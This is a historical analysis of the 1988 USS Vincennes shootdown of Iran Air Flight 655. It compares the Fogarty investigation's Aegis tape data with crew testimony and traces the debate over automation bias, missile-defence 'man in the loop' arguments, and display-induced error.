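# The USS Vincennes shootdown as evidence about automation bias and human control of weapons

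## What the 1988 investigation found in the tapes and in the testimony

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf at the time, and its crew took the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. Writers on automation and weapons have since cited the case as evidence that operators trust machines too much, that people merely approve what automated weapons decide, that bad displays cause fatal errors and, most recently, that operators reject machines that are right.

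The main official record of the shootdown is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), also called the Fogarty report after Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry. The Vincennes's Aegis system, which joined radar, computers, displays and missiles, stored its computer data on magnetic tape. The report bears on arguments about operators and machines because Fogarty could compare the altitude, speed and identification signals recorded for Iran Air Flight 655 with what crew members had called out to one another and what they told him afterwards.

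### How Fogarty built the evidence

General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, appointed Fogarty to investigate on 3 July 1988, the day of the shootdown. Fogarty was Crist's own director of policy and plans. According to the Fogarty report, he reached Bahrain with five officers on 5 July, began interviews aboard the ships the next day, held formal hearings from 13 to 19 July and submitted his findings on 28 July. The captain of the Vincennes, Will Rogers, was a party to the hearings, as were the admiral commanding the task force and two of Rogers's officers. One was the tactical action officer, who ran the fight against the surface boats. The other, whose radio call sign was Golf Whiskey, advised Rogers on the air war.

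A courier took the tapes to the Naval Surface Warfare Center at Dahlgren, Virginia. Analysts there copied the data from the computers for the radar, the weapons control system, and the command and decision system. The command and decision system was the part of Aegis that held each aircraft's position, speed, altitude and identification signals. The analysts copied everything except less than one per cent of one weapons-control tape, and they rated the missing part non-critical. The head of Dahlgren's Aegis office testified that his analysts had never worked with better data.

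The analysts used this material to reconstruct the airliner's flight second by second, from the first detection at 47 nautical miles to the missile strike. They also reconstructed much of what the crew did, including which aircraft an operator had selected, which buttons he pressed, and which figures his character read-out, the small text display on his console, would have shown for that aircraft. Fogarty then added the witnesses' statements to the same timeline and underlined the entries that came from tape. He could only estimate when some of the events the witnesses remembered had happened.

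The analysts could determine much less about the three men at the top, Rogers, Golf Whiskey and the tactical action officer. The three men sat at consoles of the Aegis display system, whose data nobody could extract, so no tape shows which aircraft any of them had selected or whether he looked at its altitude.

Two instruments and witness testimony support the finding that the airliner was climbing. The Vincennes's radar measured a steady climb to 13,500 feet at the moment of the strike. The airliner's own transponder, which sent its altitude to the ship in coded replies, showed a steady climb to 12,900 feet three seconds earlier. Witnesses from the frigate Sides, about 18 miles away, also remembered a climbing aircraft, though Fogarty had no data tapes from that ship. For the finding to be wrong, the ship's radar and an independent instrument on the aircraft would both have to have made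 the same error.

The Vincennes witnesses' testimony conflicted so plainly with the tapes that Fogarty asked for two Navy medical officers, a psychiatrist and a physiologist, to assess whether the situation had affected the crew's ability to perceive the data and pass it on. The two arrived after the hearings had closed, so no one could question them there, but Fogarty relied heavily on their conclusions in his opinions about the crew's psychology.

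### What Aegis held and what the crew reported

The radar picked up Flight 655 at 06:47 Greenwich time, as the plane left Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian military shared with civil airlines. Rogers turned the firing key at 06:54:05. Two missiles left the ship about seventeen seconds later and hit the airliner at 06:54:43. The table compares values from the Fogarty report's timeline, with distances in nautical miles.

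| | Recorded on the tapes | Reported or remembered by the crew |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude at 25 miles | 8,400 feet, climbing | 12,000 feet, the highest point before a descent (an air tracker) |
| Altitude at 22 miles | 9,200 feet, climbing | 10,300 feet (the combat systems coordinator) |
| Altitude at 15 miles | about 11,000 feet, climbing | 7,700 feet (an air controller); 11,000 feet (the tactical information coordinator) |
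| Altitude at launch, 10 miles | 12,950 feet, climbing | 7,800 feet (the air tracker); 10,000 feet and falling (the tactical information coordinator) |
| Speed in the last minute | about 380 knots | 445 to 450 knots |
| Identification signal | Mode III, code 6760, throughout | Mode II, code 1100, and Mode III, code 6675 |

The wrong values entered official message traffic on the day of the shootdown. The ship's report at 16:30 Greenwich time described the target as an F-14 fighter at 7,800 feet and descending, flying at 445 knots and replying in Mode II with code 1100. The task force commander had noted nearly two hours earlier that Flight 655 was overdue at Dubai.

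Fogarty concluded that the supervisor of the air controllers had taken the figure of 7,800 feet from a radar reading made after the missiles struck. The radar had kept tracking the aircraft, which was at 7,800 feet and falling towards the sea 33 seconds after the strike. The identification supervisor, a radio operator and the air tracker also remembered the number, which the air tracker said he could not get out of his mind, and it appears in the ship's report. Fogarty did not extend his explanation to these other accounts, but it seems likely that at least some of the men saw a true reading after the shot and later remembered it as coming before. If so, much of the testimony about a descent is evidence of how memory works after a disaster, and only weak evidence of what anyone saw before Rogers fired.

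The speed error was less harmful than the altitude error. Rogers gave increasing speed as one of his reasons for firing, and the aircraft was accelerating, from 232 knots at 44 miles to 385 at launch. The reported speed also could not distinguish an airliner from a fighter. According to Fogarty's findings, an Airbus normally climbs at 350 to 370 knots and cruises at 450 to 460, while Iranian F-14s flew at 350 to 400 on patrol and 500 to 550 when intercepting. The true speed fit a patrolling F-14 about as well as a climbing Airbus, and the false one fit an Airbus in cruise. Fogarty listed sixteen grounds for the captain's decision and named two points on which the information given to Rogers conflicted with the recorded data, the descent and the Mode II signal.

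Aircraft carry transponders that answer a ship's query with a code, a system called identification friend or foe (IFF). Only military aircraft use Mode II, while both civil and military aircraft use Mode III. Flight 655 sent only Mode III, and its manufacturer had never delivered an Airbus fitted for Mode II. The identification supervisor nevertheless read a Mode II code, 1100, on a separate indicator. It probably came from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The crew associated that code with Iranian F-14s, and the supervisor announced an F-14.

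The F-14 identification had no single clear origin. Several men believed the first mention of an F-14 had come from the ship's signals intelligence room, but the staff there denied it. Fogarty thought the alert had probably come from there. Crist noted the denial and gave more weight to the supervisor's announcement. Crew members remembered the Mode III code as 6675, but the tapes show 6760, a discrepancy Fogarty attributed to imperfect recall. Operators on the Sides also misremembered the code, as 6707 or 6710, yet two of them said they had judged the aircraft to be a regular commercial flight. The captain of the Sides also judged it no threat, though his decision was easier because the aircraft was not heading for his ship.

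The Vincennes taped its warnings to the aircraft on the civil and military distress frequencies, and Fogarty compared them with the computer data. At 06:49 an operator gave the altitude as 4,000 feet. At 06:51 the warnings on both frequencies gave 7,000 feet. At 06:52 the military warning gave 9,000 feet, and a later civil one, with the aircraft 20 miles away, gave 10,000. All of these altitudes agreed with the command and decision system. The right altitude was therefore on the consoles, and men were reading it aloud less than two minutes before Rogers turned the key. But the crew identified the aircraft inconsistently, calling it an Iranian fighter and then an F-14 on the military frequency, and only "unidentified" or "unknown" on the civil one.

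The tapes undermine some of the testimony. The air tracker said he gave warnings on the military frequency. He remembered the aircraft reaching 12,000 feet at 25 miles and then descending until it was 20 miles away. But the military warning from that minute gave its altitude as 9,000 feet, and the civil warning, at 20 miles, gave 10,000. He also remembered giving speeds about 100 knots lower than those on the civil frequency. On tape, the speeds given on the two frequencies differ by three knots in one minute and are the same in the next.

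The warnings show that members of the crew had the correct altitude until the aircraft was about 20 miles away. The Sides gave the 06:53 warning, and the next one from the Vincennes, at 06:54, included a course and a speed but, according to the timeline, no altitude. Testimony is therefore the only evidence of what the crew were saying about altitude during the last stretch, when the altitude reports went wrong.

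At least one man in the combat information center, the room from which the crew ran the battle, read the data correctly and recognized that the aircraft might be commercial. At about 06:51 he saw it rising slowly through 8,000 or 9,000 feet, jumped up and called "possible COMAIR" (commercial aircraft) to Rogers and Golf Whiskey. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge the call.

### How the false altitude reached the captain

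The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer, reported on the aircraft over an internal voice circuit. According to the Fogarty report, the ranges and altitudes Rogers received on this circuit were correct until the aircraft was about 15 miles away, at roughly 06:53:45. The coordinator then began to report that it was descending.

In the endorsement he attached to Fogarty's findings, Crist wrote that the coordinator spoke up at every pause because he feared that officers busy with the Iranian gunboats would forget the aircraft. The coordinator reported that it was losing 1,000 feet per mile and gaining speed, and towards the end he was yelling. His character read-out would have shown the aircraft climbing the whole time.

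Golf Whiskey accepted the reports and passed them to Rogers as fact. Rogers had his attention, and his own display, on the boats and on a gun with a jammed round. The large screen display in front of him, a wall-mounted map, could not show altitude in real time. He also had a character read-out but did not usually use it, because he thought his operators were better trained to read one. In the last half minute, all his information about the aircraft's altitude came from Golf Whiskey, who got it from the coordinator.

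A second officer should have been able to catch the mistake. The ship had its own anti-air warfare coordinator, but Rogers had moved his best air-defence officer out of that post to serve as Golf Whiskey, and the replacement had not completed his qualification. Fogarty found that the change had reduced the coordinator largely to a console operator. He also thought that the tactical information coordinator saw the replacement as a weak leader and began to lead in his place. Crist concluded that the arrangement had in effect removed a double check. Golf Whiskey was also handling the radio reports to the task force commander, on both the surface battle and the aircraft, and Fogarty thought this reduced his ability to assess the aircraft for himself.

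Golf Whiskey could still have checked the read-out on his own console. Crist wrote that a quick look would have shown increasing altitude, and that the officer made no attempt to confirm what he was hearing. There is no tape of that console, so this rests on testimony, but Golf Whiskey was testifying against his own interest. He said he had come to realise that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". He had worked with these men and thought them reliable, and he had no reason to doubt them when they reported falling altitude and rising speed at short range.

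The testimony establishes that the last false report reached Rogers through people, and that the officer relied on his colleagues when he could have checked the report in a moment. The computer had the altitude right, so the case is hard to cite as simple trust in a computer. But the testimony does not show that the officer distrusted or rejected the computer. He had reason to suppose that the men on the circuit were reading from consoles like his own, so he may have believed he was hearing the computer's data. The identification that made the reported descent so alarming had also started with an electronic reading.

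The timing of the first report of a descent is less certain than Crist or Fogarty suggested. The coordinator testified that he reported a declining altitude at 11 miles, possibly at 10, and at 9, and that he remembered no change in altitude between 15 and 11. The tapes show the aircraft at 12 miles at the start of 06:54 and at 10 miles when the first missile left. Interpolation puts it between 11 and 12 miles away when Rogers turned the key. If the coordinator had his ranges right, his first report of a descent came seconds too late to influence the decision.

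Rogers recalled that a report of decreasing altitude was among his reasons for firing, and Fogarty concluded that he had received such reports just before he turned the key. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, endorsed the findings and put the first such report 20 to 30 seconds before the decision. A recording would settle what was said, but Fogarty's list of the circuits the ship was taping omits internal nets 15 and 16, which the men involved were using. The only evidence of the reports, which later writers regard as the immediate human error, is therefore what witnesses remembered.

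### Two explanations of the descent report

Fogarty offered two explanations and did not choose between them. The better known is psychological. He wrote that stress, fixation on a task and unconscious distortion of data "may have played a major role". After the brief Mode II reading, the coordinator and the identification supervisor became convinced that the aircraft was an F-14. The coordinator then appeared to have distorted the flow of data unconsciously, to fit a scenario he already held, which the Fogarty report calls scenario fulfilment. Crist quoted a medical opinion that the concept "could" apply to the case, but the opinion went no further than that. It described how a person in this state may reject data that do not fit and misperceive other data in ways that "promote internal consistency".

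The other, simpler explanation is that someone mistook range for altitude. Fogarty thought it "entirely possible" that the coordinator had called out only ranges, which his listeners took for altitudes, or that he had misread his display and swapped the two numbers. An approaching aircraft's range falls even if the aircraft is climbing, so either mistake could have made it seem to be descending.

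The recorded and remembered figures fit this second account closely, although Fogarty did not make the comparison. Someone who misreads range in miles as altitude in thousands of feet will see an approaching aircraft lose exactly 1,000 feet per mile, the rate Crist gave. The coordinator remembered 11,000 feet at 15 miles, no change until 11 miles, and 10,000 feet at 10 miles. From 11 miles inward, his altitudes in thousands of feet match the ranges in miles. He also said that he began to call out the range at every pause once the aircraft was about 15 miles away, which is where Fogarty located the start of the error. Scenario fulfilment does not easily explain this timing, because the coordinator had believed the aircraft was an F-14 since about 06:50, and by Fogarty's account the altitudes on the circuit stayed correct for more than three minutes after that.

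The plainer account, that listeners misunderstood the coordinator, doesn't fully explain the testimony either, because the coordinator himself remembered a descent. He must either have misread his own display or have come to believe what others made of his words. Three other men also supported the claim of a descent. Crowe noted that it was not clear whether they had reached that view independently. There is some reason to doubt that they had, since one operator, whose console had no altitude read-out, reported hearing that the aircraft had dropped 5,000 or 6,000 feet by the time it was 12 miles away.

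The two explanations are compatible. A man who expects an attack may be quicker to misread a number as a dive and slower to notice the mistake, and the officers who hear him may be too. Crist nonetheless called the psychological account the most reasonable explanation, while Crowe wrote that the investigation had failed to reconcile the reported descent with the data. Scenario fulfilment is best treated as a plausible hypothesis about one or two men, because the medical officers who proposed it arrived after the hearings and Fogarty presented a competing hypothesis alongside it.

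### Three official answers on whether the errors mattered

The senior officers who signed the document agreed that Rogers had acted properly on the information he had, but differed on whether better information would have changed the outcome. Later interpretations of the case are divided on the same question.

Fogarty judged that Aegis had performed excellently. In opinion A.6, he added that Rogers "might not have engaged" if he had relied only on the command and decision system for tactical information. Elsewhere in the report, Fogarty called altitude one of the most useful indicators that an aircraft over those waters had no hostile intent, so on this view an error about altitude distorted some of the best evidence available.

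Crist went further in his endorsement of 5 August, writing that the altitude and speed reports had directly influenced the decision to fire and that the last one, of an aircraft descending rapidly towards the ship, "may have been pivotal".

Crowe, writing on 18 August, found the misreading of altitude the most puzzling mistake but thought it "unlikely that this one piece of information would have settled the issue". He argued that even at its true altitude of more than 13,000 feet, an aircraft nine miles away was low enough to attack the ship. Mode III would not have cleared it either, since an attacker could send the same signal as a disguise. Without the F-14 identification, the crew would have left the aircraft as "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. In Crowe's account, Rogers decided to fire because a battle was already under way and an aircraft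 from a partly military airfield was flying straight at the ship, gave off no electronic emissions that identified it, answered no warnings and left him almost no time.

Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci sided with Crowe. At the press conference reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*, he said that none of the errors had been crucial on its own and that even together they did not appear to change the picture decisively.

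The dispute is over what Rogers would have done about an unidentified aircraft that was climbing. In Crowe's favour, Rogers had told the task force commander at about 28 miles that he meant to fire at 20, based on the F-14 identification and before any false altitude reached him. He also needed to act before the aircraft came much closer than ten miles, regardless of what the coordinator reported. But Rogers did not fire at 20 miles, which counts against Crowe. Crist explained the delay by the lack of any electronic emissions to confirm the threat. If Rogers was waiting for confirmation, he may well have found it in a report that the aircraft was diving at him.

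The rules of engagement also weaken Crowe's position, more than he acknowledged in his endorsement. As Fogarty quoted them, they required positive identification before a ship could declare an aircraft hostile and engage it, unless the aircraft showed hostile intent or committed a hostile act. Without the F-14 identification, the case for firing rests on intent. Without the reported descent as well, the evidence of intent is that the aircraft was climbing on a closing course and not answering its radio. Rogers might still have judged this sufficient, but it is a good deal weaker than what he heard. The label Crowe appealed to, "assumed hostile", came from a standing order to mark every track out of Iran as an assumed enemy. Crist wrote that he would have that order corrected.

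Crowe's recommendations are in some tension with his conclusion. He wanted Golf Whiskey or the ship's air-warfare coordinator to confirm important reports, such as one of descending altitude, especially when they change the assessment of the situation just as a captain is close to firing. This recommendation makes most sense if such a report can affect the captain's decision.

Fogarty's "might not" seems the most defensible of the three answers. It claims less than Crist's and requires less confidence than Crowe's about what a hypothetical captain would have done. It also leaves the practical question open, since no captain in a gun battle could have worked from a single read-out and ignored his crew.

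### Gaps, censorship and the Navy's interest

Fogarty reported without the flight recorder or any wreckage, neither of which Iran had supplied. They would have helped mainly to show what happened aboard the airliner, such as whether its pilots heard the warnings, and would probably have added little to the finding about altitude.

Censorship of the report affects the question of automation more directly. Two versions are in circulation, and the more heavily cut one is apparently the text the U.S. Department of Defense released in August 1988. It omits the entire section on combat-system doctrine, the pre-set rules by which Aegis could query, label or raise alerts about aircraft without waiting for an operator. In the fuller version, the first paragraph of that section appears to be blacked out, though a better copy might show otherwise.

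Nothing in the legible doctrine indicates that the computer itself marked Flight 655 as an enemy. One rule could automatically apply the label "assumed enemy", but only to tracks flying at 1,150 knots or more. Another rule produced alerts, but no aircraft triggered it during the engagement. An operator gave the airliner its first hostile label by hand, following the standing order on tracks from Iran. The contents of the missing paragraph are unknown, so an automatic rule may still have played some part.

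The more heavily cut version available in 1988 also kept readers from checking the official conclusions. It deletes nearly all of the rules of engagement, including the requirement of positive identification. It also leaves blank an entry, included in the fuller text, recording that the Vincennes entered Iranian territorial waters during its fight with the boats.

The chain of command that the inquiry examined also ran it. Crist commanded the forces in the Gulf, appointed Fogarty, an officer on his own staff, to investigate them, and then reviewed the result. Fogarty found no negligence or culpable conduct by anyone. According to the Los Angeles Times, his panel still recommended a non-punitive letter of censure for the officer coordinating the air defence, but Carlucci dropped it because so much publicity would make any letter a punishment. All this is a reason for more caution about the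 judgments of blame and about Crowe's argument that the errors made no difference, but not a reason to distrust the tapes, whose central finding embarrassed the ship.

Both critics and supporters of Rogers have disagreed with the report. According to the Black Vault, an online archive of released government records, some analysts blamed him for reckless and aggressive behaviour. The archive also holds a June 1992 thesis that applied regression and correlation to Fogarty's figures to try to reconcile the recorded data with the witnesses' memories. The thesis supported Rogers, who argued that the mismatch was due to a problem with the airliner's track number and the presence of another aircraft.

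## 1988 to 1991: the first dispute over whether the machine or the crew had failed

The argument about the Vincennes's computers began on the day of the shootdown, more than six weeks before the Pentagon released Fogarty's report. Admiral Crowe gave the first figures at a Pentagon briefing that Sunday afternoon, and they were wrong. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Downs Iran Airliner; 290 Dead* (1988), he put the aircraft outside the commercial air corridor and said that it had flown straight at the ship at about 450 knots, descending and gaining a little speed. He also said that the crew had received "electronic indications" of an F-14, and that the missile had hit at 7,000 to 9,000 feet.

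These numbers closely resemble those in the ship's message that day, so Crowe was probably relaying what the crew believed. But Time later wrote that he had announced that Aegis had tracked a target at 520 miles an hour and 7,500 feet, descending towards the ship. If Aegis had recorded that track for a climbing airliner, it had failed badly. For about a month, then, the crew's mistake counted as evidence that Aegis had failed.

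Crowe himself made only modest claims about Aegis. In *Crowe*, a partial transcript printed in the Los Angeles Times, a reporter asked how one of the fleet's most sophisticated ships could have misidentified the aircraft. Crowe answered that Aegis "does not defy the laws of physics" and that a radar blip reveals little about an aircraft's type, especially when the aircraft is approaching head-on. He also said the operators had only about four minutes between picking up the target and declaring it hostile. When asked why they had thought it was an F-14, he cited other electronic information, which was classified, so outsiders had to guess what the computers had shown the crew.

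Long-standing critics of Aegis suspected the worst, and the Los Angeles Times' *Beyond Visual Range* gathered their objections. They objected that the Navy had developed the system for a fleet battle against the Soviet Union in the open ocean, then sent it into a narrow gulf full of airliners. Tom Amlie, an Air Force analyst, took the shootdown as more proof that the United States could not fight reliably against targets too far away to see. But an unnamed military expert in the same article pointed out that Aegis was automatic in everything except identification, which people decided. This was closer to the eventual findings than the more dramatic coverage that followed.

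On 11 July the Washington Post, citing senior military officials, reported that the computers had produced the wrong conclusion about the airliner and that Rogers had believed it. The RISKS Digest (1988), an electronic forum on the hazards of computing, reproduced much of the story. Its writers suggested that the passengers might be the "first known victims of 'artificial intelligence'", by which they meant machines that make deductions and give people recommendations. They wrote that Aegis could determine whether an unseen object was friend or foe and display the answer in words.

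The legible record contradicts the central claim, since crew members supplied both the hostile label and the F-14 identification.

Some computer scientists doubted the story at once, in a discussion headed "does AI kill?" in the AIList Digest (1988), a mailing list on artificial intelligence. Ted Jardine of Boeing dismissed the idea that Aegis had an AI component. Bill O'Farrell of Syracuse University suggested that a program that matched a radar return and a transponder code to the word "friend" or "foe" was doing little more than "table look-up". He also warned that the officials might be confused or have their own reasons for blaming AI. James King, of the computer company NCR, accepted that the system had made a bad recommendation but thought the decision to fire was still a human one. None of them had the tapes, and much of their discussion of responsibility assumed the Post's facts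 were correct.

### The argument against missile defence

The case quickly entered the debate over the Strategic Defense Initiative, or Star Wars, President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. Congress had insisted that any such system keep a "man in the loop", a person who would make the final decision to fire. The physicist Peter Zimmerman argued in *Man in Loop Can Only Be as Flawless as Computers* (Los Angeles Times, 18 July) that the Vincennes had shown this requirement was worth little.

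Zimmerman ran a project on missile-defence policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute. In his account, the Aegis computers classified the Airbus as probably hostile, and the captain simply accepted that classification. He argued that a missile-defence commander would be worse placed, because he would rely on similar radars and programs, his targets would be beyond the curve of the Earth, and he would have no other information with which to challenge the computer. He would be "captive to the computer" even though he had formal authority to refuse.

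Zimmerman then described how a mistake could spread. American computers might wrongly classify a radio transmission from a Soviet satellite as an attack on the defences. Designers would probably have programmed them to treat doubtful signals as hostile, since a real attack would begin by disabling the defences. The American commander would approve firing on Soviet satellites, Soviet computers would classify this as the start of a war, and the Soviet commander would be just as dependent on his own machines. Zimmerman did not think more simulations would solve the problem, because nobody would have anticipated the events that mattered.

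Zimmerman's account of the Vincennes was wrong. Unlike the commander he imagined, Rogers had correct information on his own console. Zimmerman's argument about missile defence could still hold without the example. If every fact a commander has comes from one system, his approval adds little protection against that system's errors. Whether missile-defence commanders would be in that position depends on sensor design and the time available, and the events in the Gulf are weak evidence about either. If anything, Rogers's experience suggests a danger Zimmerman left out, that people relaying data from a correct computer to a commander can introduce errors.

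David Parnas, a computer scientist and prominent critic of missile-defence software, wrote to the RISKS Digest (1988) to correct a newspaper that had misquoted him. He thought it ludicrous that people who could not tell an F-14 from an Airbus should promise software able to tell Soviet warheads from decoys built to resemble them. But he said that nobody should expect a system meant mainly to stop low, fast missiles to distinguish between types of aircraft. In his view, the crew had made the error if they took the warning "threat" to mean that the system had identified a military aircraft. He thought there was far too little information to judge, and that the Aegis software might not have been involved.

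One of Parnas's two points weakens the other. If Aegis was never meant to distinguish an airliner from a fighter, its failure to do so is weak evidence about software designed to make such distinctions. The comparison better illustrates how hard the problem is, since nobody had disguised the Airbus.

Other contributors thought the argument over components missed the point. Clifford Johnson asked whether Rogers's decision should be called a "computer-prompted reflex", and what probability of hostility could justify firing at a blip. Herb Lin, who moderated a separate list on arms issues, wrote that the military had known for twenty years that identification was an unsolved problem. He argued that some other failure would follow this one, whatever its cause, and that the real question was why the Navy was in the Gulf. Unusually, his argument did not depend on what the tapes showed.

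The missile-defence comparison also reached the Senate. Under *VINCENNES (U.S.S.)*, the Congressional Record index lists the article "What if the Vincennes Had Been Star Wars?" and remarks on the reliability of weapons, both from 22 September. By then the Pentagon had spent a month blaming the crew's reading of the data.

### The August reversal

Officials and news reports had begun to contradict the official account in July. The Pentagon backed away from the claim about the air corridor within days. The Sunday Times of London reported that British electronic eavesdroppers had found the airliner on its correct path and climbing. Then officials told reporters that two American frigates, the Sides and the Montgomery, had seen it flying level or climbing. According to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Gulf Ships Reported Jet Not Descending*, Pentagon officials had stressed that the Vincennes's radar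 was designed to be far more accurate than the frigates' equipment. That was a poor defence of the claim that the airliner was descending, because the Vincennes's own radar data agreed with the frigates' observations.

In early August, ABC News reported that Fogarty would blame human error and that Aegis had functioned well. The Christian Science Monitor's *Stress of first-time combat blamed for downing of Iranian jet* cited press reports that the ship's computer records showed a slower, climbing aircraft. Time headlined its account "Blaming Men, Not Machines". The table compares the main July claims with the investigation's findings.

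| Claim in July 1988 | Who made it | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| The airliner was outside the air corridor | Crowe | It was in its assigned airway |
| It was descending at about 450 knots | Crowe | It was climbing at about 380 knots |
| It sent a military signal as well as a civil one | The Pentagon | It sent only Mode III |
| Aegis malfunctioned | Critics of Aegis | Analysts found no anomalies in the data |
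| The computer judged it hostile | The Post's officials; Zimmerman | An operator applied the label by hand |

Some people in Washington suspected that the leak was meant to protect Aegis, which the Navy's carrier groups relied on. A congressional aide told Time that the Navy could not let the system fail. The Navy certainly had that motive, but reports from the frigates and from London had pointed to a climbing aircraft before the leak. The suspicion is more reasonable about the broader verdict that the equipment had performed well, because a system can produce accurate data and still be one that crews cannot use properly in combat.

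Crowe continued to defend Rogers after the figures he had first cited proved wrong. The Los Angeles Times editorial *Tragedy Without Blame* observed that the official report echoed what Crowe had concluded within hours of the shootdown. In July he had argued that Rogers had little time, had a duty to protect his ship and faced an aircraft that Iran should not have sent over a battle. None of these arguments depended on the aircraft descending. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reported Crowe's statement at the August press conference that Rogers had never received clear evidence that the aircraft had *not* come to join the surface fight. This standard put the burden of proof on the airliner and could have led to the same result even if the altitude reports had been correct.

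Critics of Aegis also changed their argument. Representative Denny Smith, an Oregon Republican, had said in July that this type of radar had proved flawed almost every time in recent Navy tests. In August, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Air Incident*, he cited a new report by the General Accounting Office, the investigative arm of Congress, and complained that the tests had never put crews under realistic stress. In *Why did the Navy shoot down 290 civilians?*, Scott Shuger, a former naval officer, pointed out that nobody had posted the airline schedule on the ship's status boards or loaded it into the computers. A crewman had to search the fine print of an airline guide after the aircraft appeared, and he missed the flight although it was listed. Shuger called this a human failure rather than a mechanical one, but he mainly blamed the people who planned and trained for the deployment.

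### Psychologists and the case for a system failure

The American Psychological Association provided a panel of five psychologists for a House Armed Services Committee hearing on 6 October 1988. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that they described a "glass cockpit" syndrome, in which a flood of technical information, poor crew communication and outside stress combine to produce serious errors of judgment. The name refers to the computer screens that surround modern pilots. They also warned that complicated devices often isolate the people who most need to talk to one another.

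The men in the Vincennes's combat information center had plenty of data and little time, and the false altitude report spread because they were talking to one another. In *Iran Air Flight 655 and the USS Vincennes*, Gene Rochlin (1990) wrote that much of the psychologists' testimony concerned decisions under stress and the government's failure to fund enough research on them, a subject in which they had a professional interest. He thought their more important point was that "operator error" no longer explained accidents in complex technical systems, and he complained that neither Congress nor the Navy pursued it.

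Rochlin, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that the Navy's investigation had asked whether Rogers was justified given what he knew, when it should have asked why his understanding was so far from reality. Once the Navy had cleared the crew of culpable conduct and declared that Aegis had worked, it could only attribute the deaths to the misfortunes of war. Rochlin considered the praise for Aegis the most misleading statement of all, because a warship includes its people, procedures and equipment, and if together they destroy an airliner, the system has failed, whichever part made the immediate mistake.

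Rochlin borrowed a distinction between control and management from the political scientist Martin Landau. An organisation with correct information and a reliable model of what will happen can exercise control, by comparing events with the model and correcting any departure. In management, the organisation accepts that its information is uncertain and its model rough, and revises both as it goes, as an outfielder does while judging a fly ball. Rochlin thought that Aegis and its training had prepared the crew for control. They expected uncertainty to come from an enemy trying to deceive their sensors, and had little practice in forming a second explanation of an ordinary but confusing track. Under pressure, they followed the script they already had.

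Rochlin's evidence came partly from aircraft carriers, where he and his colleagues had watched crews train for combat. On a carrier, the tactical action officer combines reports from many sources into a single picture of the threat. Rochlin argued that on the Vincennes this officer had become just another source of input, and the captain's main role was to authorise the missile system to fire. He also blamed the Navy for putting an expensive air-defence ship in confined waters, where it was nearly as vulnerable to speedboats and mines as an ordinary destroyer, and where the captain's awareness of its value added to the pressure on him. Rochlin did not accept stress as an excuse, because any warship has to work under it.

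The investigation supports much of Rochlin's account, including the distracted officers and the lack of a double check. But the double check was missing because of how Rogers had assigned his officers, so it is poor evidence about Aegis ships in general. Rochlin also compared carriers on exercise with a cruiser in combat. He treated Mode III as a purely civilian signal, which made the identification look easier than it was. The shootdown might never have happened without Aegis, as he suggests, but this is untested.

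Chris Hables Gray, who wrote about Aegis for a computing conference in 1990, later argued in *War and Information Technology* that any system that fails through human error, including a computer system, has still failed. In a published reply, James Nugent objected that Aegis had never been in automatic mode and had not decided to fire, although he agreed with Gray about the poor interface and the lack of relevant training. They were partly addressing different questions, since Gray was judging the outcome and Nugent was tracing its cause. Gray's principle is a sound standard for judging a weapon, but it applies to every failure and so cannot be used to identify what to repair. Their shared complaint about training also needs some qualification, because officials said in 1988 that the crew's preparatory drills had included a hostile aircraft approaching among commercial flights.

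### The comparison with the Sides

Rochlin's most striking evidence was the frigate Sides, whose crew had simpler equipment and judged the aircraft correctly. He wrote that the two ships had faced "precisely the same circumstances", and that the high-technology system had failed where the low-technology one had not. Later in the paper he acknowledged that the Sides was a less attractive target and under less pressure, which undercuts his claim that the circumstances were the same.

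The ships' different circumstances could explain the result without reference to technology. The Sides was outside the gun battle and the airliner was not closing on it, so its captain, David Carlson, could wait. On the Vincennes, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study*, the crew had come to see the airliner as the leading part of a coordinated attack by aircraft and gunboats. The evidence from the Sides is also testimony given after everyone knew the aircraft was an airliner.

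Still, the comparison shows that a crew could identify the aircraft correctly from the signals available that morning. Two of the ship's operators took it for a pilgrim flight, and the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* explains how Carlson came to a similar view. He had heard that the contact was an F-14, but he had time to test that identification. He ordered radio warnings, then had his missile radar lock on to the aircraft. A military pilot with a warning receiver would probably have reacted. The aircraft did not react, gave off no emissions typical of an F-14 and kept climbing gradually, so Carlson concluded that it was an airliner.

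This does not show that simpler equipment helped, since one man on the Vincennes saw the same climb on Aegis and suspected an airliner. His example is better evidence than Carlson's because he worked in the same room as his crewmates, with the same system and during the same battle. The Montgomery would also be a useful comparison, because it and the Vincennes were both firing at the gunboats. But the claim that the Montgomery's radar showed the aircraft level or climbing came from anonymous officials, and it does not show what the ship's crew thought the aircraft was.

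Carlson did not pass on his conclusion. According to the Navy's history office, he assumed that the Aegis radar gave the Vincennes a better picture than his own. He was right about the radar, but he could not have known that the men using it were about to report a descent. A message from the Sides would have given Rogers an opinion from outside his crew, though he might have acknowledged it and carried on, as he did with the call of "possible COMAIR".

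## From 1988: the display as the cause of the error

Rochlin and the psychologists had judged the ship, its crew and its equipment as one system, without settling what exactly was wrong with the equipment. A narrower argument, based on Fogarty's own findings, is that Aegis had the correct data but displayed them in a way that misled the crew. If so, the shootdown was a case of interface-induced error, in which the way a system displays data or takes commands makes a mistake likely even though the data are correct.

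A display can create a false belief, or it can fail to expose one that came from somewhere else. The argument tends to merge these two claims. Both are reasons to redesign the display, but it causes the error only in the first case. The evidence that a display created a false belief is fairly good for the F-14 identification and weak for the reported descent.

### Altitude as a bare number

Rogers and his senior officers faced four flat screens, each 42 inches square. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, these screens showed every aircraft as a symbol on a map, with a line showing its speed and direction. An operator could attach a label of up to 24 characters to any track. The screens could also give an aircraft's identity, range, bearing and course, but not its current altitude.

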